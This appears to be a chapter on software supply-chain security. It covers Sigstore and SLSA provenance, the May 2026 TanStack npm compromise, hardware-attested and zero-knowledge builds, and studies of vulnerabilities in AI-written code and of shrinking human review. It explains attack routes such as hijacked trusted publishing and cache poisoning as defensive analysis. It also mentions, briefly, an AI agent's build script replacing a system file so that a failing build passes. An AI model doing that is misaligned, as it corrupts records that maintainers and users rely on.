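Someone who steals a permanent signing key can sign anything until the owner notices. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, gives each build a new key that is useful for only a few minutes. npm introduced provenance attestations based on Sigstore in 2023, and PyPI followed in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026).

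For the date library, signing works like this:

1. The build platform gives the running job a token that names the repository, the workflow file and the branch or label. The platform signs the token so that others can check it. Developers call this a workload identity, because it belongs to a running job and not to a person.
2. The job creates a new pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority.
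3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the job's identity.
4. The job signs the provenance statement with the private key and then discards the key.
5. Sigstore adds an entry for the signature to Rekor, a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones.

The certificate has expired by the time a user installs the library, but the log entry shows that the job made the signature while the certificate was valid. A maintainer can also watch the log for signatures in the project's name that the project didn't make. Companies that don't want to publish the names of private projects can use a time-stamping service instead.

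Registries can accept the same kind of token for uploads, which is called trusted publishing. The maintainer registers a repository and workflow with the registry, and only jobs from that workflow can then publish this way. Maintainers don't have to keep a registry password on a laptop, where an AI agent could find it. Many registries still accept ordinary passwords and tokens unless the project turns them off.

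The weak point is the job, because hostile code that obtains the token while the job runs can sign and publish as the project. The certificate would still correctly name the repository and workflow, and the log entry would look ordinary.

### Five checks before installation

Provenance has no effect until someone compares it with what they expected. The verifier may be a registry, a package manager or the user. For the date library, it makes five checks:

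1. **Signature.** The verifier checks that nobody has changed the record since the signing, and that the key or certificate is one it recognises.
2. **Artifact digest.** It computes the digest of the downloaded file and compares it with the one in the record. Otherwise, an attacker could attach the genuine record of a good release to a bad file.
3. **Builder.** It looks up the builder in its own list of accepted platforms. If the list contains only the hosted release service, a package that an agent built on the maintainer's laptop fails here.
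4. **Repository and commit.** The repository must be the project's official one. An attacker can copy the date library, change the copy and build it on the same respectable platform, which then signs a truthful record that names the wrong repository. The commit should be the one behind the release label or, for a company that reviews its dependencies, the one its reviewers read.
5. **Parameters.** The verifier compares the build type and the external parameters with the expected values, and rejects any parameter it doesn't recognise. This catches a build of the right commit with the wrong workflow file or a dangerous option.

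SLSA's recommended checks include the repository but not the exact commit, so the fourth check here is slightly stricter. A verifier can also check the records of the dependencies, and of their dependencies in turn, but it eventually has to stop because the chain soon reaches old compilers that have no record.

SLSA describes three sources for the expected values. A verifier can accept the first version it sees and compare later ones with it, which fails if the first version was already bad. The project can declare its repository and workflow, but an attacker who takes over the project's account must not be able to change that declaration acting alone. In Go, a package's name is the location of its repository, so the project doesn't need to declare it separately.

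None of this protects a user who asks for the wrong package. An attacker who registers a package name that language models tend to invent also owns the repository behind it, and can build the package on an accepted platform and truthfully declare that repository. The package then passes all five checks. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* adds that most package signatures establish who built a package, not which registry supplied it. If a company's internal packages have no provenance, a public package with the same name as one of them may therefore not look suspicious.

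A registry that runs these checks at upload protects all its users, but not from a compromise of the registry itself. Checks at installation protect against that. A separate monitoring service can also check packages and publish its findings, but somebody has to act on them.

### What the four Build Levels require

Version 1.2 of SLSA grades builds from Level 0 to Level 3. Its model of an attack is easy to write down. Let P be the expected parameters, which produce the honest artifact X, and let P′ be other parameters, which produce the hostile artifact Y:

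build(P) = X

build(P′) = Y

The attacker wants a record that claims build(P) = Y. They can interfere with the honest build so that it produces Y, or run the build with P′ and falsify its record. Each level makes such a record harder to obtain.

| Build Level | Requirement | What it prevents, if someone verifies the record | Whom the user must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Nothing | Everyone who could have changed the file |
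| 1 | A record of how the platform built the package, with or without a signature | Honest mistakes, such as a release from the wrong commit | The same people, because the record is trivial to forge |
| 2 | A hosted platform generates and signs the record | Changes to the package or record after the build | The platform and everyone who can influence the build |
| 3 | The platform also isolates builds from one another and keeps its signing secrets away from the build steps | Tampering during the build by outsiders, other builds or people with stolen credentials | The platform's operators, the project and its dependencies |

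At Level 3, a build must not be able to read the platform's secrets, influence another build that runs at the same time, leave anything behind that affects a later build, or put false entries into a cache that another build uses. The platform also must not open services that let anyone influence the build remotely, unless the record lists those interactions. These rules apply even between two builds of the same project.

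The one exception is that the build steps may supply the artifact's digest, even at Level 3. This gives a hostile step little extra power, because a step that can supply a malicious file's digest could probably have produced that file anyway.

SLSA doesn't measure code quality, so a date library built at Level 3 can still return the wrong time for Sydney. It also doesn't cover a maintainer who deliberately publishes malware or a malicious employee who controls the build platform. Platform operators may assess themselves or hire an outside auditor, so the amount of evidence behind a Level 3 claim can vary widely.

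A SLSA level applies to one build, regardless of the levels of its dependencies. SLSA defines it this way because if a project could reach Level 3 only after all its dependencies had, everyone would have to wait for the oldest and least active projects. A Level 3 library may therefore contain a time-zone package with no provenance.

SLSA doesn't currently require hermetic builds either. A draft version had a stricter fourth level that required pinned dependencies, hermetic builds, reproducible builds and a complete list of dependencies in the record. These requirements may return in a future Build Level 4. For now, a build can meet Level 3 even if its script downloads the latest time-zone table from a website and the record doesn't mention the table. Leaving out hermeticity makes the levels easier to adopt, but users need to ask about it separately.

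Agreement between independent rebuilders is one way to meet SLSA's requirements. SLSA makes this optional because some builds are hard to reproduce, and because a company with secret source code would have to show that code to outsiders or run several independent build systems itself.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a group of open-source JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two per package, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026), which summarises TanStack's investigation, gives the same figures.

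The packages stole passwords and keys from any machine that installed them, then used those credentials to infect other packages that the victim maintained. The attack reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral, according to the SLSA project. However, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, reports that an error by the attackers stopped the credential theft from working in the Mistral packages.

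Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the victims. Its *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that the attack hit the company the same day. The security firm Mandiant later investigated and found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to users.

Attackers published malicious versions of TanStack packages through the project's trusted publishing setup. According to *CVE-2026-45321* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), they used the project's legitimate publishing identity without modifying its publishing workflow. The malicious packages therefore had valid npm provenance, which correctly named TanStack's repository, release workflow and main branch. A user who checked the signature, digest, builder, repository and workflow would have found nothing wrong.

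Security companies soon described this as a defeat for SLSA's highest level. The SANS Internet Storm Center, relying on Wiz, StepSecurity and Snyk, called it the first documented npm attack to ship malware with "valid SLSA Build Level 3 provenance". It concluded that provenance no longer means a package isn't malicious.

The SLSA project replied that the signatures were valid but the level was wrong. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, because the platform behind it doesn't isolate builds as Level 3 requires. Three of the required properties failed in this attack:

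- One build could put false entries into a cache that another build used.
- A build could reach the identity that signs the provenance.
- One build could influence the environment of a later build.

The project is right about its own definitions, since Level 3 explicitly rules out false cache entries and a platform that allowed them didn't meet it. A signature can't certify a level. The verifier assigns the level from its own list of builders, and a list that put this builder at Level 3 was wrong.

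For a user in May 2026, the correction would have changed very little. The malicious versions passed if the user accepted Level 2. Requiring Level 3 would have blocked them, but it would also have blocked every legitimate package that had only npm's built-in provenance, so few people could have used that rule. The SLSA project acknowledges that the malicious versions would have passed a check for the expected builder.

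The reply is also unclear about Level 2. The specification requires the platform, not the build, to generate the record at that level. The reply describes it this way in one passage, but elsewhere places Level 2 provenance "within the build's own trust context". If the second description fits npm, hostile code in the build could have produced the record, and even Level 2 seems generous. But the specification sets no minimum strength for protection at Level 2, so the second description may be loose wording rather than a contradiction.

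A Level 3 platform would have stopped this attack, as the project claims. It would not have fixed the initial configuration error that let outsiders' code access the project's trusted environment. SLSA doesn't grade such settings, and a similar error could expose publishing credentials in another way. On GitHub, developers currently reach Level 3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own. Users then have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

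Even with perfect isolation between builds, hostile code can enter through an ordinary dependency. If the time-zone package tampers with the date library while the library builds, a Level 3 platform produces an accurate record of a compromised build. Pinned inputs and review are needed to address that case.

One useful warning came from outside the provenance. Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed because TanStack's tests had found a problem. The SLSA project suggests an alert whenever a failed run publishes something, which would have revealed this attack within minutes. This check takes little effort and is worth having, but a careful attacker could avoid triggering it.

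An independent rebuild would also have produced different files. But Solarin and colleagues could not rebuild matching copies of nearly half of the npm packages with provenance, so a mismatch alone might not have raised suspicion. An outside researcher raised the alarm, and GitHub published its advisory less than five hours after the last upload.

### How many packages have provenance

Solarin and colleagues surveyed Crates.io, npm, PyPI and RubyGems and found that between 2.0% and 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry, had provenance for their latest release. On RubyGems, only 1,799 packages did. For Crates.io, they counted packages that used trusted publishing. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) points out that Crates.io records the repository and commit of such an upload but doesn't provide a signed attestation. The survey's figures therefore overstate how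 many packages have a signature to check.

Signed provenance is much more common among active packages. Santos-Grueiro studied npm packages with at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026 and found signed provenance for 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. Registries contain many abandoned packages, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The typical download is therefore more likely to have provenance than the typical package, but rejecting every package without it would still exclude more than 93% of packages in each of the four registries.

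Some projects stop providing provenance after they start. Of 188 packages that had published a stable release with provenance or a similar attestation, 19 (10.1%) later published a stable release without one. A user who notices that provenance is missing therefore can't assume an attack.

### What it costs to produce a record

Level 1 is meant to fit a project's existing build process. For Level 2, the maintainer has to move releases from a laptop to a hosted platform. The platform and publishing tools then produce and sign the record automatically, where the registry supports it. Level 3 is mostly work for platform operators, and SLSA warns that it usually requires significant changes to existing platforms.

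When a project runs builds on its own machines, any machine that helps produce the record has to meet the same requirements as the platform, including secure key storage and isolation between builds. A small project would usually do better to use a shared platform that someone else secures.

Provenance attestation also makes publishing less flexible. A maintainer who has always published through one workflow may urgently need to fix an old version that the workflow no longer works for. Publishing by hand is quicker, but the release then has weaker evidence of how it was built than earlier ones. This mostly affects users whose tools treat the weaker evidence as a sign of an attack.

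### What it costs to verify one

Santos-Grueiro measured this drawback with pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript. Since November 2025, pnpm has had an optional setting that blocks a release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. In pnpm 10, trusted publishing ranks highest, then provenance, then no evidence. The rule is meant to catch uploads made with a stolen password, which often lack the evidence that the project's normal workflow leaves.

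With this setting on, pnpm 10.29.3 couldn't install the latest version of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages (1.6%) and 76 of 997 recently updated ones (7.6%). In most cases, it blocked a dependency rather than the package itself, but one blocked dependency stops the whole installation.

One harmless release caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages. In June 2023, the developers of semver, a package that compares version numbers, fixed a security flaw and published the fix with provenance. A month later, a maintainer published the same fix for an older line of versions by hand, without provenance, as 6.3.1. pnpm blocks that release as a possible takeover, even though it is a security update that many popular tools need.

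Users respond by adding exceptions. Of the 4,516 public GitHub repositories that Santos-Grueiro found using the setting, 37.1% exempted at least one release, and 994 exempted semver 6.3.1. Exempting one exact version does little harm, but 290 repositories exempted whole packages, which turns off the check for any future attack on those packages.

The setting would have caught only a minority of known attacks. Santos-Grueiro examined npm's malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 and found 1,654 established packages that attackers had compromised. Only 289 (17.5%) had earlier evidence to compare with, and the rule would have flagged at most 12.0% of the 4,229 malicious versions. The share depends heavily on a few large campaigns, so a different period could give a very different result.

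The rule flagged none of the 119 malicious versions, in 46 packages, that attackers sent through a project's own trusted publisher. TanStack's 84 versions may account for most of these. In a closer study of 12 attacks with stolen credentials, the rule flagged 17 of 41 malicious releases, but the attackers could have avoided detection for 15 of those 17 by adding evidence. They had little reason to add it while hardly anyone checked, but that may change if more people turn the setting on.

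A waiting period did better in the same 12 attacks. The malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, so a strict one-day delay would have kept out 36 of the 41. The provenance rule flags the other five, so using both would have stopped all 41. The delay still has the drawback for urgent fixes described earlier.

If pnpm loosened the rule to compare each release only with others on the same line of versions, it would accept the harmless semver 6.3.1, and up to 59 of the 92 failed installations would succeed. But it would also accept a malicious release of axios, a popular package for web requests. The attacker published axios 0.30.4 from the maintainer's account without provenance, just as the maintainers had published 0.30.3, so the evidence that pnpm compares would not distinguish the two releases.

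Checking the signer's exact identity causes even more false alarms. Of 165 packages with at least two Sigstore signatures, 75.8% triggered an alert because the identity in the certificate had changed. Often only the branch or label had changed. The date library's certificate would name v1.8.3 for one release and v1.8.4 for the next, so each release would appear to have a new signer. Ignoring the branch and label reduced the share to 13.9%. Santos-Grueiro recommends checking the repository and workflow file, accepting any label, and checking the branch only for projects that maintain several lines on separate branches.

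Registries could prevent many of these false alarms by letting a project declare which workflows may publish it and refusing every other upload. This rule would have refused the same 17 malicious releases as pnpm's rule, before anyone could install them. But maintainers would have to send every fix through a declared workflow, including fixes for old versions. The developers of uuid, a package that generates identifiers, have already done this once. In April 2026, they published a security fix by hand as version 13.0.1, which pnpm blocks. Five days later, they released it again through their trusted publisher as 13.0.2, which pnpm accepts.

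## Builds attested by hardware or by cryptographic proof

Even at SLSA's Level 3, users have to trust whoever controls the build platform. In the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a maker of network management software, intruders took over the company's build server and replaced a source file during compilation. They did not alter the repository, so the change was found only when investigators examined the build machines (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, *Attestable Builds*, 2025). A dishonest administrator could do the same. Independent rebuilding can expose such tampering, but only if the build is reproducible and somebody repeats it.

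Two newer methods try to prove that a particular build took place, without requiring anyone to repeat the build or trust the platform's operator. Attested builds use evidence from the processor, while zero-knowledge compilation uses a mathematical proof.

### What the processor signs

A trusted execution environment is part of a processor that protects running code from the rest of the machine. Recent versions from AMD and Intel can protect a whole virtual machine, often called an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that the host never receives. An administrator can still shut the enclave down but shouldn't be able to read or change its contents through software.

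The processor also measures what it loads into the enclave. For each component, such as the firmware or the kernel, it updates a single value:

new measurement = H(old measurement, digest of the component)

H is a hash function, so the final value depends on every component and their order. The processor can sign this value with a key that traces back to its manufacturer, and anyone can check the signature remotely.

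In the system that Hugenroth and colleagues designed, a build of the date library would work like this:

1. The build service starts a fresh enclave from a public machine image, and the hardware measures the image.
2. A small recording program in the enclave starts a sandbox.
3. Software in the sandbox downloads the library's source and build instructions, and sends their digest to the recorder. The recorder accepts a source digest only once, before any of the project's code runs.
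4. The build runs in the sandbox. From this point, the recorder treats the sandbox as hostile.
5. The sandbox reports the digest of the finished package.
6. The recorder asks the hardware for a signed report that contains the image's measurement, the source digest and the package digest.
7. The service publishes the report in a public log and destroys the enclave.

A hostile build script could report a false package digest in step 5, but users would detect it when they compare the digest with the file they downloaded. A false source digest would deceive them, so the recorder locks in the source digest before the build begins.

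Kettle, which Arko and Asad (2026) describe in *Kettle*, is a similar system from the company Confidential.ai. It writes a full provenance file in SLSA's format, listing the source commit, dependencies, toolchain and finished files. The processor then signs a report that includes:

report data = SHA-256(provenance file), nonce

Whoever requests the build supplies the nonce, a one-time number that ties the report to that request. One signature therefore protects the whole record.

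To verify a package, the user checks the processor's signature, the machine image's measurement, and the digests of the provenance file and the package. The record must also name the right repository and commit, as with ordinary provenance.

### Recognising the machine image

An attacker could start an enclave on a genuine processor with an image that inserts a backdoor into everything it builds. The attestation's signature would still be valid, so users have to know which measurement to expect.

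Kettle's developers make the machine image itself reproducible. Anyone can rebuild it from public source, compute its measurement and add it to a list of accepted images. The image doesn't depend on the project, so a single reproducible image can support any number of programs that aren't reproducible. Hugenroth and colleagues also recommend a reproducible first image, but didn't produce a fully verified one for their prototype. They showed that the prototype can build two of the image's main components, the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler.

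A known measurement also lets a company with secret source code check that it is talking to a genuine enclave before it sends anything to Kettle. The company can then send the source over an encrypted connection that ends inside the enclave. Its customers can later confirm that a program came from the commit an auditor read, without seeing the source themselves.

### A sandbox inside the enclave

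The measurement describes only the enclave's state when it starts. The hardware protects the recorder from the host but not from the build running beside it.

This matters especially when an AI coding agent has written the build scripts, since perhaps nobody has read them closely. The scripts also run code from dependencies. If a malicious time-zone package gained administrator rights in the enclave, it might alter the recorder or get the processor to sign a false record. The signature and measurement would still be correct, because the image was clean when it started. An agent's script could also damage the record by accident, for example by replacing a system file to make a failing build pass.

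Hugenroth and colleagues therefore put a sandbox between the build and the recorder. Kettle doesn't have one yet, but Arko and Asad list it as future work, along with a system-call filter and a way for the kernel to cut off the network once the inputs have arrived. They argue that the chain of digests and signatures holds without the filter or the cut-off. But that chain is of little use if the build can change what the recorder writes, so some barrier between them seems essential for code that nobody has reviewed.

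The description of Kettle is also inconsistent on this point. To argue that Kettle meets SLSA's Level 3, Arko and Asad place its control program in a separate virtual machine from the build. Elsewhere, they say Kettle assembles the provenance file inside the enclave where the build runs. If the second description is correct, a hostile build can't steal the processor's signing key but may be able to use it, much as hostile code in a sandbox can use a password held by a proxy.

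Neither system guarantees a hermetic build, so a file that the agent's script downloads can enter the library without appearing in the record. Hugenroth and colleagues rely on projects to pin their dependencies, though their sandbox can keep a signed log of all its network traffic for later investigation. A fresh enclave contains nothing from earlier builds, but a script could still fetch a tampered file from a shared cache.

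### What attested builds cost

Hugenroth and colleagues tested their prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They built five Debian packages that weren't reproducible at the time, four other small programs, Clang and the Linux kernel. None needed source code changes, and moving a project to the system typically meant editing fewer than ten lines of its build platform configuration.

Building everything in sequence took 82 minutes in a container on a normal server. Starting an enclave took 42 seconds on average. Once an enclave had started, the same builds took 94 minutes (14% longer) with an ordinary container as the inner sandbox and 134 minutes (62% longer) with gVisor. The table shows the compilation times for some of the programs.

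| Program | Normal server | Enclave with container | Enclave with gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyCC, a small C compiler | 5.7 s | 5.8 s | 8.5 s |
| iPXE, which starts computers over a network | 53 s | 49 s | 196 s |
| Neovim, a text editor | 185 s | 167 s | 312 s |
| Linux kernel, compiled with GCC | 273 s | 279 s | 534 s |
| Clang | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |

Some programs compiled faster in the enclave, probably because it keeps all its files in memory. The 14% figure depends on a container that shares the enclave's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let the build reach the recorder. The gVisor figures are more relevant for unreviewed AI-written scripts.

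For the date library, the 42-second start would probably take longer than the build. A service can avoid this wait by starting enclaves in advance, and a maintainer who releases once a month would hardly notice it. Arko and Asad give no measurements of Kettle's speed.

### Attacks on the hardware

Hugenroth and colleagues also checked their design with Tamarin, a tool that searches a formal model of a protocol for possible attacks. Tamarin found attacks when users skipped the checks on the record, but none when users did the checks. The model is based on the assumption that the hardware works, which recent research has weakened.

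BadRAM, an attack published in 2025, made AMD processors report the measurement of one image while running another. It normally required physical access to the machine, but some memory manufacturers had left a chip unlocked, which made the attack possible through software. AMD fixed the flaw with a firmware update. The attack couldn't falsify the firmware version in the signed report, so users can reject builds from machines without the update.

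TEE.fail, published in 2026, is more serious. According to *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), TEE.fail showed that someone with physical access can extract the signing keys of current trusted execution environments by intercepting traffic between the processor and its memory. The equipment costs less than $1,000. An attacker with such a key can forge a report for a build that never took place. Checking the firmware version wouldn't help if the key came from an up-to-date machine.

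Hugenroth and colleagues argue that tampering with builds is harder than stealing secrets, because the attacker needs continuing access to the machines. This is true of interfering with a running build, but a thief who copies a signing key once can keep using it elsewhere. If a key leaks, Hugenroth and colleagues propose withdrawing every report from the affected machines and rebuilding the software on newer hardware, but someone has to discover the theft first. Imamura points out that reproducibility helps here too, because a rebuild then gives the same file and only the report needs replacing. If the build is not reproducible, users have to install a new file.

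Arko and Asad exclude invasive physical attacks from the threats that Kettle addresses. Hugenroth and colleagues know of no successful attack on Nitro Enclaves, but acknowledge that researchers have less access to that hardware. Nitro also relies on Amazon's hypervisor and special cards outside the main processor. The prototype can therefore protect users from a build service that rents Amazon's machines, but not from Amazon.

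Imamura recommends that a party with no reason to cheat should host the enclaves, such as a cloud company with well-guarded data centres. The maintainer of the date library shouldn't expect strangers to accept reports from an enclave run at home. Users no longer have to trust every administrator with remote access, but they still have to trust the company to control physical access to its machines.

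Another safeguard is to run the same reproducible build in enclaves from several hardware makers and accept only a result that all of them produce. Hugenroth and colleagues show that this protects users as long as one maker's hardware is sound, even if they don't know which. The protection is weaker if one attacker can physically reach all the machines, so different companies should host them. The builds would also still share a compiler, so a compromised compiler could affect all of them.

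### Proving a compilation mathematically

Zero-knowledge compilation doesn't need special hardware. Ron and Monperrus (2026), in *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation*, run a compiler inside a zero-knowledge virtual machine. This program imitates a simple processor and turns every instruction and memory access into mathematical constraints. It then produces a proof that the whole calculation satisfied them. For a compiler C, source file s and output a, the proof establishes that

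C(s) = a

The publisher and the user first agree on the exact compiler binary. The user then computes the digest of the source, compares it with the one attached to the proof, and checks the proof against the compiler's identity. Nothing in this process has to be secret. Ron and Monperrus chose zero-knowledge proofs because they let users check a calculation without repeating it.

The researchers tested 252 C files, each between 0.14 and 83 kilobytes: 200 randomly generated programs and 52 files from the cryptography libraries OpenSSL and libsodium. They chose the library files by hand because ChibiCC, the small teaching compiler they used, doesn't support everything in C. All 252 compilations produced valid proofs. When the researchers changed the compiler, source or output, or reused a proof for another file, verification failed as it should.

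| Measurement | Random programs | Library files |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to compile normally | 0.009 s | About 0.002 s |
| Median time to compile and produce a proof | 79 s | 81 to 82 s |
| Longest time to compile and produce a proof | 979 s | 137 s |
| Median time to check the proof | 50 s | 49 s |
| Largest proof file | 114 MB | 9 MB |

For files of this size, the method has no practical advantage for someone who has the source and the compiler, because compiling the file again takes a fraction of a second and checking the proof takes almost a minute. Checking time grew very little with file size, so a proof could save time on a very long compilation. But producing proofs for the random programs took about 8,600 times as long as normal compilation. At that rate, producing a proof for a 49-second compilation, which is about as long as checking a proof takes, would take almost five days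 on the same computer.

The proofs also stop at assembly code, so a user of the date library would still need other evidence for the assembler, the linker and the packaging tool. Ron and Monperrus expect proving to become faster, as it has in the past. Imamura considers current proof systems impractical for a whole software build.

### Whom and what the user has to trust

The table compares these methods with ordinary rebuilding.

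| Method | What the user has to trust | What the method requires |
|---|---|---|
| Independent rebuilding | At least one of the rebuilders and its machine | A reproducible build and access to the source |
| Attested builds by Hugenroth and colleagues | The hardware maker, the machine image, the inner sandbox and whoever has physical access to the machine | A suitable processor |
| Kettle | The hardware maker, a machine image that users can rebuild, the code that runs during the build and whoever has physical access to the machine | A suitable processor and pinned dependencies |
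| Zero-knowledge compilation | The proof system's mathematics and software | Small source files and a compiler that runs in the virtual machine |

With every method, the user also has to trust the compiler and the source code. The advantage of rebuilding is that users can choose rebuilders who are independent of one another, or rebuild the program themselves. The date library has public source and a simple build, so making it reproducible is probably a better use of the maintainer's time than moving the build to an enclave. Attested builds are more useful for secret source code and for large programs that nobody has managed to make reproducible.

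## Reviewing AI-written code and deciding what may be deployed

An attested build can prove which source code the date library came from, but not that the code is safe. Suppose the agent that fixed the summer time bug also wrote the function that loads the time-zone tables. The function adds a zone name, such as "Paris", to the path of the tables' folder and opens the resulting file without checking that it is inside that folder. If a booking website lets visitors choose the zone name, a visitor might be able to use this flaw, called path traversal, to make the site open other files on its server.

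The tests pass in the sandbox because they use only ordinary names, so they miss the flaw. It then passes unchanged through a hermetic build, independent rebuilding and attestation. Once someone finds the flaw, the provenance records help identify which releases contain the faulty commit.

### Security flaws in AI-written code

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding agents on 450 tasks based on 150 known vulnerabilities in seven programming languages. Each vulnerability had three tasks: rewriting the functions that had contained it, rewriting the whole files, and rebuilding a larger part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do without mentioning security. Hidden tests then checked whether the code worked and whether a replayed attack succeeded against the running program.

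The agents' code worked in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but it both worked and resisted the attack in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Therefore, about two-thirds or more of each agent's working solutions failed the security tests. Claude Fable 5 had the best combined score. Longer tasks made the code less likely to work but no less secure, and taking more steps didn't improve security. The agents almost never avoided flaws that depended on an unstated rule, such as who may see which records.

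Wu and colleagues chose places where real projects had already had security flaws, and they favoured difficult cases, so these figures don't mean that three-quarters of all AI-written code is vulnerable. The projects' original code fails every security test by design, so the benchmark can't show whether agents do worse than people. Each agent had one attempt and no reviewer. Some of the researchers work for Alibaba's Qwen team, whose model was among those tested and also helped write the tests and instructions, though it ranked in the middle.

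*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) points out that most benchmarks include no comparison with human programmers. Studies of code on public sites often lack one too. In a survey of 7,703 AI-attributed files on GitHub, cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), a scanner found at least one known type of weakness in 12.1% of files. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for similar human code.

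*SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses real sessions with coding agents, reports that commits written almost entirely by an agent introduced vulnerabilities at about 3.8 times the rate of commits written by people alone, and 3.2 times the rate of commits that people and agents wrote together. The count comes from Semgrep, a tool that searches code for suspicious patterns and can miss flaws or raise false alarms. People who leave everything to an agent may also work on different projects or be less experienced, so the agent may not account for the whole difference.

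*A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) found that when given random input, agent-written versions of common Linux utilities were typically as reliable as the latest human-written versions, and often more so. The researchers followed good practice for working with agents rather than accepting whatever a single prompt produced, which may have helped. Random input mainly finds crashes and hangs. The date library's path traversal flaw causes neither, so a program could do well in this test and still have serious security flaws.

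### How flaws spread through a project

Agents read the surrounding code before they write, and they may copy its mistakes. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, measured this by giving agents the same task in two versions of a project. The versions differed only in whether similar code elsewhere was safe. The effect of the surroundings is then

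gap = share of working, safe solutions with safe surroundings − share with flawed surroundings

All five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote less secure code when the surroundings were flawed. In 20 pairs of tasks from real C and C++ projects, the average gap was 35.4 percentage points.

The effect was much weaker in 96 tasks that asked for a new web application next to unrelated ones. Having flawed applications alongside the new one lowered the share of working, safe solutions by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with having none. An agent probably relies more on existing code when it has to fill a gap in a complicated project than when it starts from a full specification. The larger figure comes from only 20 pairs of C and C++ tasks, so its exact size is uncertain.

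Telling the agents to follow the existing style made the copying worse. Warning them about flawed code reduced it but didn't stop it. If the date library already has one loader without a path check, an agent asked to add a second loader may well repeat the omission. Fixing known flaws before giving an agent more work therefore protects future code as well as the current release.

When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review vulnerable code the agents had written, they identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. Asking an agent to check its work is therefore worthwhile and takes little effort. But this figure covers only vulnerable code, so it doesn't measure how often the agents would raise false alarms on sound code, which take up reviewers' time.

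### Review when output doubles

A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it joins the shared code. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

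By April 2026, the average active developer at the company was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. AI may not explain the whole increase, because output was also rising across the company for other reasons. The main estimate by He and colleagues, which compares developers with their coworkers in the same month, is a 1.46-fold increase.

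The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because more people were contributing. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each handled about twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The table applies these percentages to every 100 pull requests in early 2025. The numbers are approximate because the starting percentages may come from slightly different months.

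| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| With a human review | 89 | 211 |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39 | 65 |
| With no human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more code than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

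He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes, and those who merged AI-written code weren't especially likely to open a bug fix soon afterwards. These results are reassuring about obvious faults, but none of the measures would detect a path traversal flaw, which can go unnoticed for years. The study covers a single company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and the researchers couldn't check how it decided which changes to label as AI-written.

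Public projects show a less consistent pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. About 80% of merged pull requests without signs of AI had a human review, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a small number of very active people caused it. The rate fell below 30% for contributors classed as "fleet operators", but this group already had less review than others in early 2024, before agents were in use, when its rate was only about 50%.

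Merge speed is a poor guide to how carefully people review code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than human ones, although those from four of the five agents drew more comments. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author. Agents on public projects may get more of the easy tasks, and a plain average doesn't adjust for that.

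If a team can't review everything, it has to decide what people must still read. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking which code people no longer examine. For the date library, a correction to the manual could reasonably skip review, but a person should review any code that opens files, handles passwords, adds a dependency or changes the build, however small the change. A computer can measure the size of a change, but size is a poor basis for the rule because the missing path check would have been only a line or two.

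### The SLSA Source Track

The Build Levels described earlier grade how a platform turns source into an artifact. Version 1.2 of SLSA added a separate track for how a project creates and protects the source itself. SLSA's *Source* sets out this track's four levels.

| Source Level | What the project must do | What users learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the source in a version control system, such as Git | Exactly which revision they have |
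| 2 | Preserve the full history and issue a record for each new revision | Who changed the source, when and under which controls |
| 3 | Enforce the project's own rules on protected branches | That, for example, every revision passed the required tests |
| 4 | Have two trusted people agree to every change on protected branches | That nobody could change the source alone |

The source control system, such as GitHub, has to produce the Level 2 record when the change happens. A record reconstructed later doesn't count. The rules must also apply continuously. If the maintainer turns off the test requirement for an afternoon to push an urgent fix, the project's claim for that rule starts again from a later revision.

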